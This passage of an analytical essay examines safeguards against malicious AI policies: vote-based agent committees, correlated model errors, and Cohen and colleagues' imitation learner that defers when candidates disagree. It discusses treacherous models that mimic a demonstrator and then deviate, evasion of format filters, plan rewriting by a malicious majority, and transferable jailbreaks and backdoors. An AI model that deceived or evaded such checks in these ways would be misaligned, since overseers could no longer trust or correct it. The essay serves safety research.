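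A vote at every step can work very well when someone supplies the plan. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used GPT-4.1 mini to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. For each move, their system collected separate answers until one was k = 3 votes ahead. If an answer is right with probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, the right answer wins with probability

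$$\frac{p^k}{p^k+(1-p)^k}.$$

For p = 99%, the vote goes wrong about once in a million moves. The model's actual error rate was lower, and the system finished without a mistake.

Every prompt contained the strategy and the current position of the disks, and every move had one right answer, so the agents had nothing to negotiate. Their errors were still not fully independent. On some moves, the first two votes were both wrong more often than expected by chance, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues reduced these shared errors by discarding answers that were too long or badly formatted. That filter helps against a confused model, but a malicious policy could get past it by keeping its answers short and correctly formatted.

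### One committee or a hundred

If the agents can share a plan, a developer has to decide whether to keep the same three agents for a whole task or draw three new ones at every step. Either way, a malicious majority controls an average of 0.03 steps per task, but those steps are distributed differently across tasks.

| In a task of 100 steps | Same committee throughout | New committee at every step |
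|---|---|---|
| A malicious majority at one or more steps | 0.0298% | 2.94% |
| A malicious majority at two or more steps | 0.0298% | 0.043% |
| A malicious majority at three or more steps | 0.0298% | 0.0004% |
| At least one malicious member at some step | 2.97% | 95.1% |

Keeping one committee is safer if a single action can do irreversible damage, and slightly safer if the damage takes two actions. If it takes three or more, drawing a new committee each time is safer.

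However, the shared plan weakens the case for new committees, because a malicious majority at one step could rewrite the plan and later committees might follow it in good faith. The relevant risk would then be 2.94% even for a long scheme. New committees protect against long schemes only if they check the plan they inherit, which takes time and may require redoing much of the earlier reasoning.

A long task also gives a lone malicious member many chances to win a vote. Suppose a committee stays together for 100 steps, and a lone malicious member has a 1% chance of winning each vote, independently of the other votes. That member has a 63% chance of winning at least once, so the committee takes at least one harmful action in about 1.9% of tasks, compared with 1% for a single agent drawn once per task. For harms that a single action can cause, the committee is safer only if a lone malicious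 member wins fewer than about one vote in 250.

### Agreement and time to think

Engineers have long made computers more reliable by running a calculation three times and taking the majority answer. This works because correct runs all give the same result. Christiano pointed out that an agent's task may have many good answers. His example has 99 good answers and one bad answer, and each agent picks among them at random. If agents with different good answers can't agree, no procedure can reduce the failure rate below 1%.

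Accepting only answers that two agents give independently doesn't help either. Among three agents, some pair will match about 3% of the time, and one in a hundred of those matches will be on the bad answer. To do better, an agent that chose one good answer has to recognize that another is also good and that the bad one isn't.

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) gives a formal counterpart of the vote, in which the system returns an output only if enough models could plausibly have produced it and otherwise abstains. Its safety guarantee doesn't require anyone to recognize harmful outputs. But the system will abstain too often to be useful unless the safe models' outputs overlap, and the guarantee applies to each prompt separately, so it doesn't cover a plan carried out over many prompts.

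Discussion also takes time that the agents could have spent on the task. Christiano didn't know whether a developer could make up for this. Kaesberg and colleagues found that more rounds of discussion slightly lowered accuracy on a reasoning test, while more agents slightly raised it. Accuracy improved by 3.3% when each agent wrote a draft before seeing the others' answers, and by 7.4% when the agents could then exchange only their solutions. In Christiano's procedure, the agents talk before they propose, so it might work better if they proposed first.

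These experiments used models from 2024, and the right amount of discussion may depend on the model. *L-MAD* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, found that for models with 30 billion parameters or more, requiring agents to agree on an answer generally worked better than voting. Models with 8 billion parameters did better with a vote, because in discussion they tended to adopt the first or dominant argument even if it was wrong.

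### Copies of one model

All the committee figures so far assume independent draws. If the only draw happens during training, all copies of the model share its result, so the chance of a malicious majority stays at 1% for a committee of any size.

Even a small shared risk makes voting much less effective. Suppose a tenth of the 1% risk comes from training and affects every copy, while the rest arises separately in each copy. A committee of three then has a malicious majority 0.124% of the time, about four times as often as with full independence. Even a committee of a thousand would have a malicious majority at least 0.1% of the time.

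A vote also doesn't help against an input that makes every copy fail. In *universality and security amplification*, Christiano gives the example of a clever argument that would persuade him to sabotage a group. Showing it to ten copies of him would produce ten saboteurs. Voting makes corruption more likely on any input that corrupts each copy more than half the time. If each copy has a 60% chance of being corrupted, a majority of three is corrupt 65% of the time.

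*Odds Law* (2026) proves a general version of this limit. As a committee grows, its error rate approaches the probability that some shared cause makes each member more likely to be wrong than right.

### Correlated errors between different models

A developer could instead form the committee with models from different companies. Several studies have tested how independent such models are and found that they make many of the same mistakes.

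*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions and 349 models on another 12,032. When two models in the smaller group both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In the larger group the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Replacing weak models with strong ones could therefore make a committee less diverse. This measure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't show how often they fail together.

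*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested voting directly. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The weaker models in the vote probably account for some of the gap, and a developer might not know in advance which model was best. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, so the vote often missed an answer that some model had. Models that failed on the same question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

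Similarly, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas the errors of human forecasters typically have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3. Some correlation is unavoidable, since a surprising event makes every sensible forecast wrong in the same direction. By the formula for effective sample size, which *Odds Law* also applies to committees, three forecasters with a correlation of 0.77 are worth about 1.2 independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) likewise concludes that if language models judging other models' answers have positively correlated errors, adding judges can't increase the independent evidence without limit.

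These studies all measure mistakes, and malicious behaviour could be more or less correlated across models than mistakes are. Models give the same wrong answer because they learned from similar text or because the answer is plausible. If malice arose from chance events in one company's training run, another company's model might well be free of it, even if the two models shared most of their factual errors. Two malicious models from different companies might also have different goals, and so might not vote for each other's proposals. But if malice came from text that every company trains on, or from a training method they all use, a mixed committee would offer little more protection than copies of one model.

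Kalai and colleagues expect their method to work better against backdoors, which make a model misbehave on a secret prompt, than against jailbreaks. If the system needs three safe models out of five, an attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in at least three of them. But a single jailbreak often works on models from many developers, so an attacker could use it against all five without tampering with any of them.

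## Can a learner avoid acting on a malicious candidate policy?

A learner can avoid acting on a malicious candidate policy if it takes an action only to the extent that its plausible candidates agree on it, and otherwise asks a trusted person what to do. This works only if one of the candidates describes that person correctly, and in the worst case the learner has to ask extremely often.

In this example, a learner treats the two policies from the opening case as hypotheses about how a human demonstrator would do the assistant's job. It gives the benign hypothesis a weight of 99% and the malicious one 1%. The benign one is correct, and as before, the demonstrator does something harmful with probability 0.000001 at each step.

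| How the learner acts | Chance of any harm in a 100-step task | Questions to the demonstrator |
|---|---|---|
| Draws one candidate and follows it | 1.0% | 0 |
| Averages the candidates at every step | 63.4% | 0 |
| Acts only as far as the candidates agree | 0.01% | 1 |

The averaging learner does so badly because its own actions provide no evidence about the demonstrator, so its weights never change and it behaves like the step mixture. If it treated its own actions as evidence, it would become the Bayesian mixture policy and ruin 1% of tasks.

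### Why learners draw once

Drawing one candidate policy and following it for a whole episode is popular in reinforcement learning because it explores well. *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* (Osband, Van Roy and Russo, 2013) analyses a learner that starts with a probability distribution over possible environments. At the start of each episode, the learner samples one environment, works out the best policy for it, and follows that policy to the end. It then updates the distribution based on what happened. The learner therefore picks each policy with the probability it assigns to that policy being the best. This idea, called posterior sampling, dates from 1933, and Strens proposed it for reinforcement learning in 2000.

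Keeping the same sample for a whole episode matters because finding something useful can take many consistent actions. For example, a learner might swim in a river with a small reward at the downstream end and possibly a large one 20 strokes upstream, in episodes of 20 strokes. The learner gives even odds to the large reward being there, and nothing it sees on the way changes those odds. If it samples once per episode, it swims all the way up in half of its episodes. If it samples again before every stroke, it gets there only when all 20 samples include the large reward, which happens in about one in a million episodes.

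Osband and colleagues proved that a learner with S states, A actions and K episodes of T steps has an expected regret of at most

$$S\sqrt{T^3AK},$$

leaving out constants and logarithms. Their proof uses the fact that, given the data so far, the sampled environment has the same distribution as the true one. On average, then, the reward that the learner expects from its chosen policy equals the reward that the best policy would really earn. What it loses is the gap between what the sampled environment promised and what the real one delivers. Such a gap arises only if the sample is wrong about states that the learner visits, and visiting them corrects the error.

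Osband and colleagues tested the method on RiverSwim, a chain of six states in which swimming left always works and swimming right often fails. Over 10,000 steps, in episodes of 20 steps, posterior sampling had a total regret of about 69, compared with 1,260 for UCRL2, a learner that explores by being optimistic about what it hasn't tried. In a version where the environment never reset, the posterior sampling learner drew a new sample each time its visits to some combination of state and action had doubled. Its regret was then 106, compared with 3,640 for UCRL2. *Posterior Sampling for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) adapted the method to problems too large for a table of states.

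All this assumes that the learner can recover from its mistakes. If it can, a bad draw loses at most one episode's reward and provides evidence against the sampled environment. But if the learner draws a malicious candidate that does something irreversible, lowering that candidate's weight afterwards won't undo it.

### Acting on the lowest probability

Cohen and colleagues designed the learner in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* for environments that never restart. Earlier theory allowed for a driver who gets a new car after every crash, and they wanted guarantees for a driver with only one car. Their learner holds a list of candidate policies for the demonstrator, each with a prior weight w(π). It updates the weights only on actions that the demonstrator chose:

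$$w(\pi\mid h_{<t})\;\propto\;w(\pi)\prod_{k<t:\;q_k=1}\pi(a_k\mid h_{<k}).$$

Here h₍<ₜ₎ is the history before step t, and qₖ is 1 if the demonstrator chose the action at step k and 0 if the learner did.

The learner then ranks the candidates by weight and keeps a top set. The candidate in nth place belongs to the set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of the first n candidates:

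$$w(\pi_n\mid h_{<t})\;\ge\;\alpha\sum_{m\le n}w(\pi_m\mid h_{<t}).$$

A smaller α keeps more candidates in the set. The learner takes each action a with the lowest probability that any candidate in the set gives it, and asks the demonstrator to act with whatever probability is left over:

$$\theta_t \;=\; 1-\sum_a\,\min_{\pi\,\in\,\text{top set}}\pi(a\mid h_{<t}).$$

Suppose α is 0.0001 in the two-candidate example. The malicious candidate's weight of 0.01 is well above that, so both candidates are in the set. At the first step, the benign candidate gives an acceptable action a probability of 0.999999 and the malicious one gives it 0, so the learner takes it with probability 0. The benign candidate gives a harmful action a probability of 0.000001 and the malicious one gives it 1, so the learner takes it with probability 0.000001. Otherwise, with probability 0.999999, the learner asks the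 demonstrator, who almost certainly does something acceptable. The malicious candidate gave that action a probability of 0, so its weight drops to zero, and the learner works alone from the second step on.

The learner would behave the same way if the weights were swapped, with 99% on the malicious candidate and 1% on the benign one. Both would still be in the set, so the learner would still ask once and then follow the benign candidate. A learner that drew one candidate instead would ruin 99% of its tasks.

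The method also works when the malicious candidate waits before doing harm. If it copies the benign candidate for 90 steps, the learner has no reason to ask during those steps. When the two disagree at step 91, the learner asks before anything harmful happens. The learner only has to keep the correct candidate in the set for comparison, and doesn't have to identify the malicious one in advance.

### What the theorems guarantee

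Let w be the prior weight of the demonstrator's true policy. Theorem 2 of the paper states that the true policy stays in the top set forever with probability at least

$$1-\frac{\alpha}{w}.$$

If the true policy starts with weight w = 0.1 and drops out of the set when its weight falls below α = 0.0001, it has at least a 99.9% chance of never dropping out. The reciprocal of its weight starts at 10 and would have to exceed 10,000 for the policy to drop out. Because this reciprocal is positive and never rises on average, the chance that it ever gets that high is at most 10/10,000, or one in 1,000.

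Theorem 1 limits how often the learner asks. If |𝒜| is the number of possible actions, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\theta_t^3\right]\;\le\;|\mathcal{A}|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right).$$

Because the sum is finite, the probability of asking must tend to zero, though the total number of questions can still be infinite. With two actions and the same w and α, the bound is about 5 × 10¹⁴. Since no term in the sum can exceed 1, the learner could ask at each of the first 5 × 10¹⁴ steps without violating the bound, which would take 16 million years at one step per second. Reducing α by a factor of ten makes the true policy ten times less likely to drop out, but multiplies this bound by 1,000.

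Theorem 5 covers rare disasters. Let B be any bad event in the first t steps, p its probability if the demonstrator acts throughout, and s the right-hand side of Theorem 1. The probability that B happens under the learner while the true policy stays in the top set is at most

$$\frac{t^2s}{\left(\ln\dfrac{t^2s}{27p}-3\ln\ln\left(1+\dfrac{t^{2/3}s^{1/3}}{3p^{1/3}}\right)\right)^3}.$$

The theorem assumes that neither the environment nor the demonstrator reacts to who chose an action. The bound approaches zero as p does, but very slowly, because it depends on p only through the logarithm of p. With the numbers above, the bound is below 1 only if p is less than about 10⁻³⁴⁶⁰⁰, even for a single step, so it gives no practical guarantee at these settings. The theorem is useful because it shows that an event stays unlikely if the demonstrator makes it sufficiently unlikely, however bad the event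 is.

The proof rests on a simpler inequality, which is far more useful for short tasks. While the true policy is in the set, the learner's own probability of taking an action is at most the demonstrator's. Asking the demonstrator adds θₜ times the demonstrator's probability, so the total is at most (1 + θₜ) times that probability, which is never more than double. If the demonstrator does harm with probability 0.000001 at every step, the learner's probability of doing harm is at most 0.000002 per step, or 0.02% over 100 steps. Adding the 0.1% chance that the true policy drops out of the set gives at most 0.12%, whatever the malicious candidates predict.

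Doubling is harmless for a single action but can add up if the harm comes from a combination of actions. Suppose the demonstrator splits a company's orders evenly between two suppliers, and 20 orders in a row to the first would put the second out of business. A malicious candidate predicts the first supplier 80% of the time. The lowest probabilities for the two suppliers are 50% and 20%, so the learner asks the demonstrator the remaining 30% of the time. Half of those answers name the first supplier, which therefore gets 50% + 15%, or 65%, of the orders. In a run that goes entirely to the first supplier, the demonstrator's answers never count as evidence against the malicious candidate. The chance of 20 in a row is about one in a million under the demonstrator and one in 5,500 under the learner. The demonstrator might well have placed any one of these orders, and the harm comes from the correlation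 between them.

### Three fussy clients

Cohen and colleagues illustrated the method with an imaginary travel agency. An employee recommends restaurants to three clients by choosing four features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. Each client wants each feature with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so there are 3¹², or about half a million, candidate policies. Clients quit if the recommendations they have received fit some other set of preferences more than 100 times better than their own.

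The imitator, with α set to 10⁻¹⁴, ran for 32,768 steps with each of 20 random seeds. It asked the employee an average of about 487 times per run, and no client ever quit. A client needed a recommendation at three of every eight steps, so the imitator asked at about 4% of the steps that required a decision. At step 1,000 of one run, plausible candidates gave one combination of features probabilities from 11% to 44%, so the imitator chose it on its own with probability 11%.

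If all candidates started with equal weight, Theorem 1 would have allowed a sum of about 2 × 10⁵⁰, so the method can do far better than its guarantee. But the experiment included the true policy among the candidates by design, and none of the others was malicious. Half a million simple guesses about restaurant preferences are much easier to sort out than policies that agree with the demonstrator until a strategically chosen moment.

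### How many questions would malicious candidates cost?

The 2021 post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* announced the paper. The inner alignment problem is that a learning process may select a model with goals of its own, which performs well until it can gain by performing badly. Readers called such models treacherous, and much of the discussion was about how many of them a learner would have to deal with.

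One reader described a case in which the learner must ask at every decision. There are N decisions and N candidates, one of them correct. At one decision, which the learner can't identify in advance, all the wrong candidates predict the same catastrophic action. At each of the others, a single wrong candidate objects to the right action. The decisions all look alike to the learner, so it has to ask N times. The number of questions grows as 1/w, and the reader thought w for a correct model of a human might be below 2 to the power −10¹⁴.

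Cohen agreed that the number of questions could be no lower than this and said that the bound he had proven was higher. He doubted that real candidates would be so well spread out. If the next thing the learner observed were the paragraph he was writing, he said, at least half of the candidates with more weight than the true one would have predicted something else. As long as each answer eliminates a constant fraction of the wrong candidates, the number of questions grows only with the logarithm of 1/w. After that, the remaining rivals could all predict the demonstrator correctly, and the number of questions would depend on the ratio of the weight on treacherous candidates to the weight on correct ones.

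They disagreed about the size of that ratio. The reader wouldn't be surprised if, among models that take a trillion bits to describe, a correct one needed 100 bits more than a treacherous one. Under a prior that halves a model's weight for every extra bit, the ratio would be 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Cohen guessed that the treacherous model would need more bits, because it must work out what the demonstrator would do and also decide when to deviate. The reader replied that part of a program isn't always simpler than the whole. A short program can generate a long one and run it, so a compressed description of a human may be shorter than a direct one.

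Cohen pointed out that the learner needs to ask only one question to eliminate a treacherous candidate, even one with a huge weight, because the candidate drops out as soon as it deviates. The learner needs many questions only if there are many separate candidates. The reader answered that if one treacherous model is 100 bits shorter than the correct one, there should be around 2¹⁰⁰ others that are also shorter, since anyone could make new ones by adding useless bits. Cohen accepted this.

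They also argued about when treacherous candidates would deviate. Deviating one at a time would exhaust the demonstrator's patience fastest, but Cohen thought no candidate had a reason to go early and be eliminated for the benefit of the rest. The reader argued that a learner willing to ask a billion times, and facing a billion competent treacherous candidates, would lose at least as much as the billionth-best opportunity for treachery was worth. Cohen replied that the learner has no fixed limit on questions and asks whenever a serious candidate deviates. He cared about the long-run share of steps that needed a question, so even delaying the treachery could count as success.

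Another commenter sketched a cheaper method for a simple case with two actions and deterministic candidates. Suppose that all malicious candidates together have a weight of at most ε, and that the correct one has a weight of at least δ. The learner discards every candidate below δ, then holds a weighted vote. It acts if one action leads by more than ε or has no opposition, and otherwise asks. A lead larger than ε can't be due to the malicious candidates alone. When the learner asks, the two sides are nearly equal, so the answer eliminates about half of the remaining weight. Once that weight is close to ε, each answer still removes at least one candidate of weight δ. The total number of questions is therefore roughly

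$$\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}+\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}.$$

With ε at 1% and δ at one in a million, that is about 10,000 questions. The first reader agreed that this settled the deterministic case, but expected the second term to become (ε/δ)², or 100 million here, if the demonstrator's choices are random and treachery can consist of small shifts in probability. He also thought that ε/δ might well be 2¹⁰⁰ or more, that running so many candidates would take too much computation, and that deferring might not be safe if many systems stopped to ask at once.

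### Many candidates waiting for the same moment

The choice of α matters most if malicious candidates deviate together. Another reader imagined 10¹⁰ equally weighted candidates, where all but the correct one want different things. The incorrect candidates expect the demonstrator to smash the machine if it misbehaves, so they imitate her perfectly until she is distracted, and then they all predict the same action, which kills her.

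Because the weights are equal, the top set contains only the first 1/α candidates. With α = 0.0001, it holds 10,000 of the 10 billion, and the correct one has a one-in-a-million chance of being included, so the learner would probably see complete agreement and act. With α = 10⁻¹¹, the set holds every candidate, the correct one disagrees, and the learner asks. Theorem 2 guarantees nothing in the first case, where α/w is a million. In the second, α/w is 0.1, so the correct candidate stays in the set with probability at least 90%.

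The same reader noticed that after the killing, the other candidates would disagree about what to do next, so the learner would ask the dead demonstrator for an action and get none. Eventually only candidates that predict doing nothing from then on would keep any weight. The learner would have converged on correctly predicting the demonstrator's inaction, which it had itself caused.

A developer therefore has to set α well below the true policy's weight, which she doesn't know. Cohen and colleagues recommend setting α a few orders of magnitude lower, but they can't give general advice on how to estimate the weight.

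### Traps that the demonstrator rarely enters

Some methods protect the learner only from actions that the demonstrator never takes. In the discussion, Cohen asked about an earlier design in which a learner defers to an adviser. Cohen wanted to know whether there was any limit on how often the learner would fall into a trap if the adviser fell into it with probability one in a billion. The design's author said there wasn't, because her proof assumed that the adviser never takes unsafe actions, although she could relax that assumption.

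Taking the lowest probability protects against such traps, even if the developer doesn't know they exist. While the true policy is in the top set, the learner enters the trap on its own with a probability of at most one in a billion, and asking the demonstrator at most doubles that. If a malicious candidate with about 1% of the weight always entered the trap, an averaging learner would enter it about 1% of the time, ten million times as often as the demonstrator.

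The first reader asked for a stronger guarantee, that the total probability of catastrophe is at most 1 + ε times the demonstrator's, with ε as small as the developer likes. Cohen thought his approach could provide this but hadn't proved it. He was 75% confident that the poor bounds were a weakness of the proof and not of the algorithm.

### If the demonstrator isn't among the candidates

Everything above assumes that one candidate matches the demonstrator exactly. Suppose none does, and every candidate in the top set gives a harmful action a probability of 1% although the demonstrator would never take it. The lowest probability is then 1%, so the learner takes the harmful action 1% of the time without asking. Cohen and colleagues concede that assuming an exact match is unrealistic in many settings. They think it is plausible that a close approximation among the candidates would be enough,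 but leave the question open.

Neural networks make the problem worse because training produces one network, not a ranked list of candidates. A developer could train several networks from different random starts and have the system ask when they disagree. Cohen and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Menda and others in which an imitator that deferred to the demonstrator in this way became more robust. But commenters expected networks from the same training process to share their errors, and Chang and colleagues' separately trained models largely shared their jailbreak failures. Cohen replied that he claimed a solution only for idealized Bayesian reasoning.

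Another commenter noted that a malicious candidate might influence the world through physical side effects of the computation that evaluates it, even if it never affects the learner's actions. Taking the lowest probability can't prevent that, and Cohen agreed that the point was worth noting. Readers also objected that an imitator can't do much better than the person it imitates, so developers would be tempted to use something else.

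*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, a follow-up by Cohen, Bengio and others, addresses this objection by letting a more ambitious policy depart from a cautious imitator within a KL limit. Because of the factor of two, this also limits how far the policy can diverge from the demonstrator. As long as the true policy stays in the top set, the imitator's probabilities are at most double the demonstrator's at each step, so the policy's divergence from the demonstrator can exceed its divergence from the imitator by at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, per step. Over 100 steps, a policy limited to 10 nats from the imitator could be at most about 79 nats from the demonstrator, or 10.7 if the candidates disagreed at only one step.
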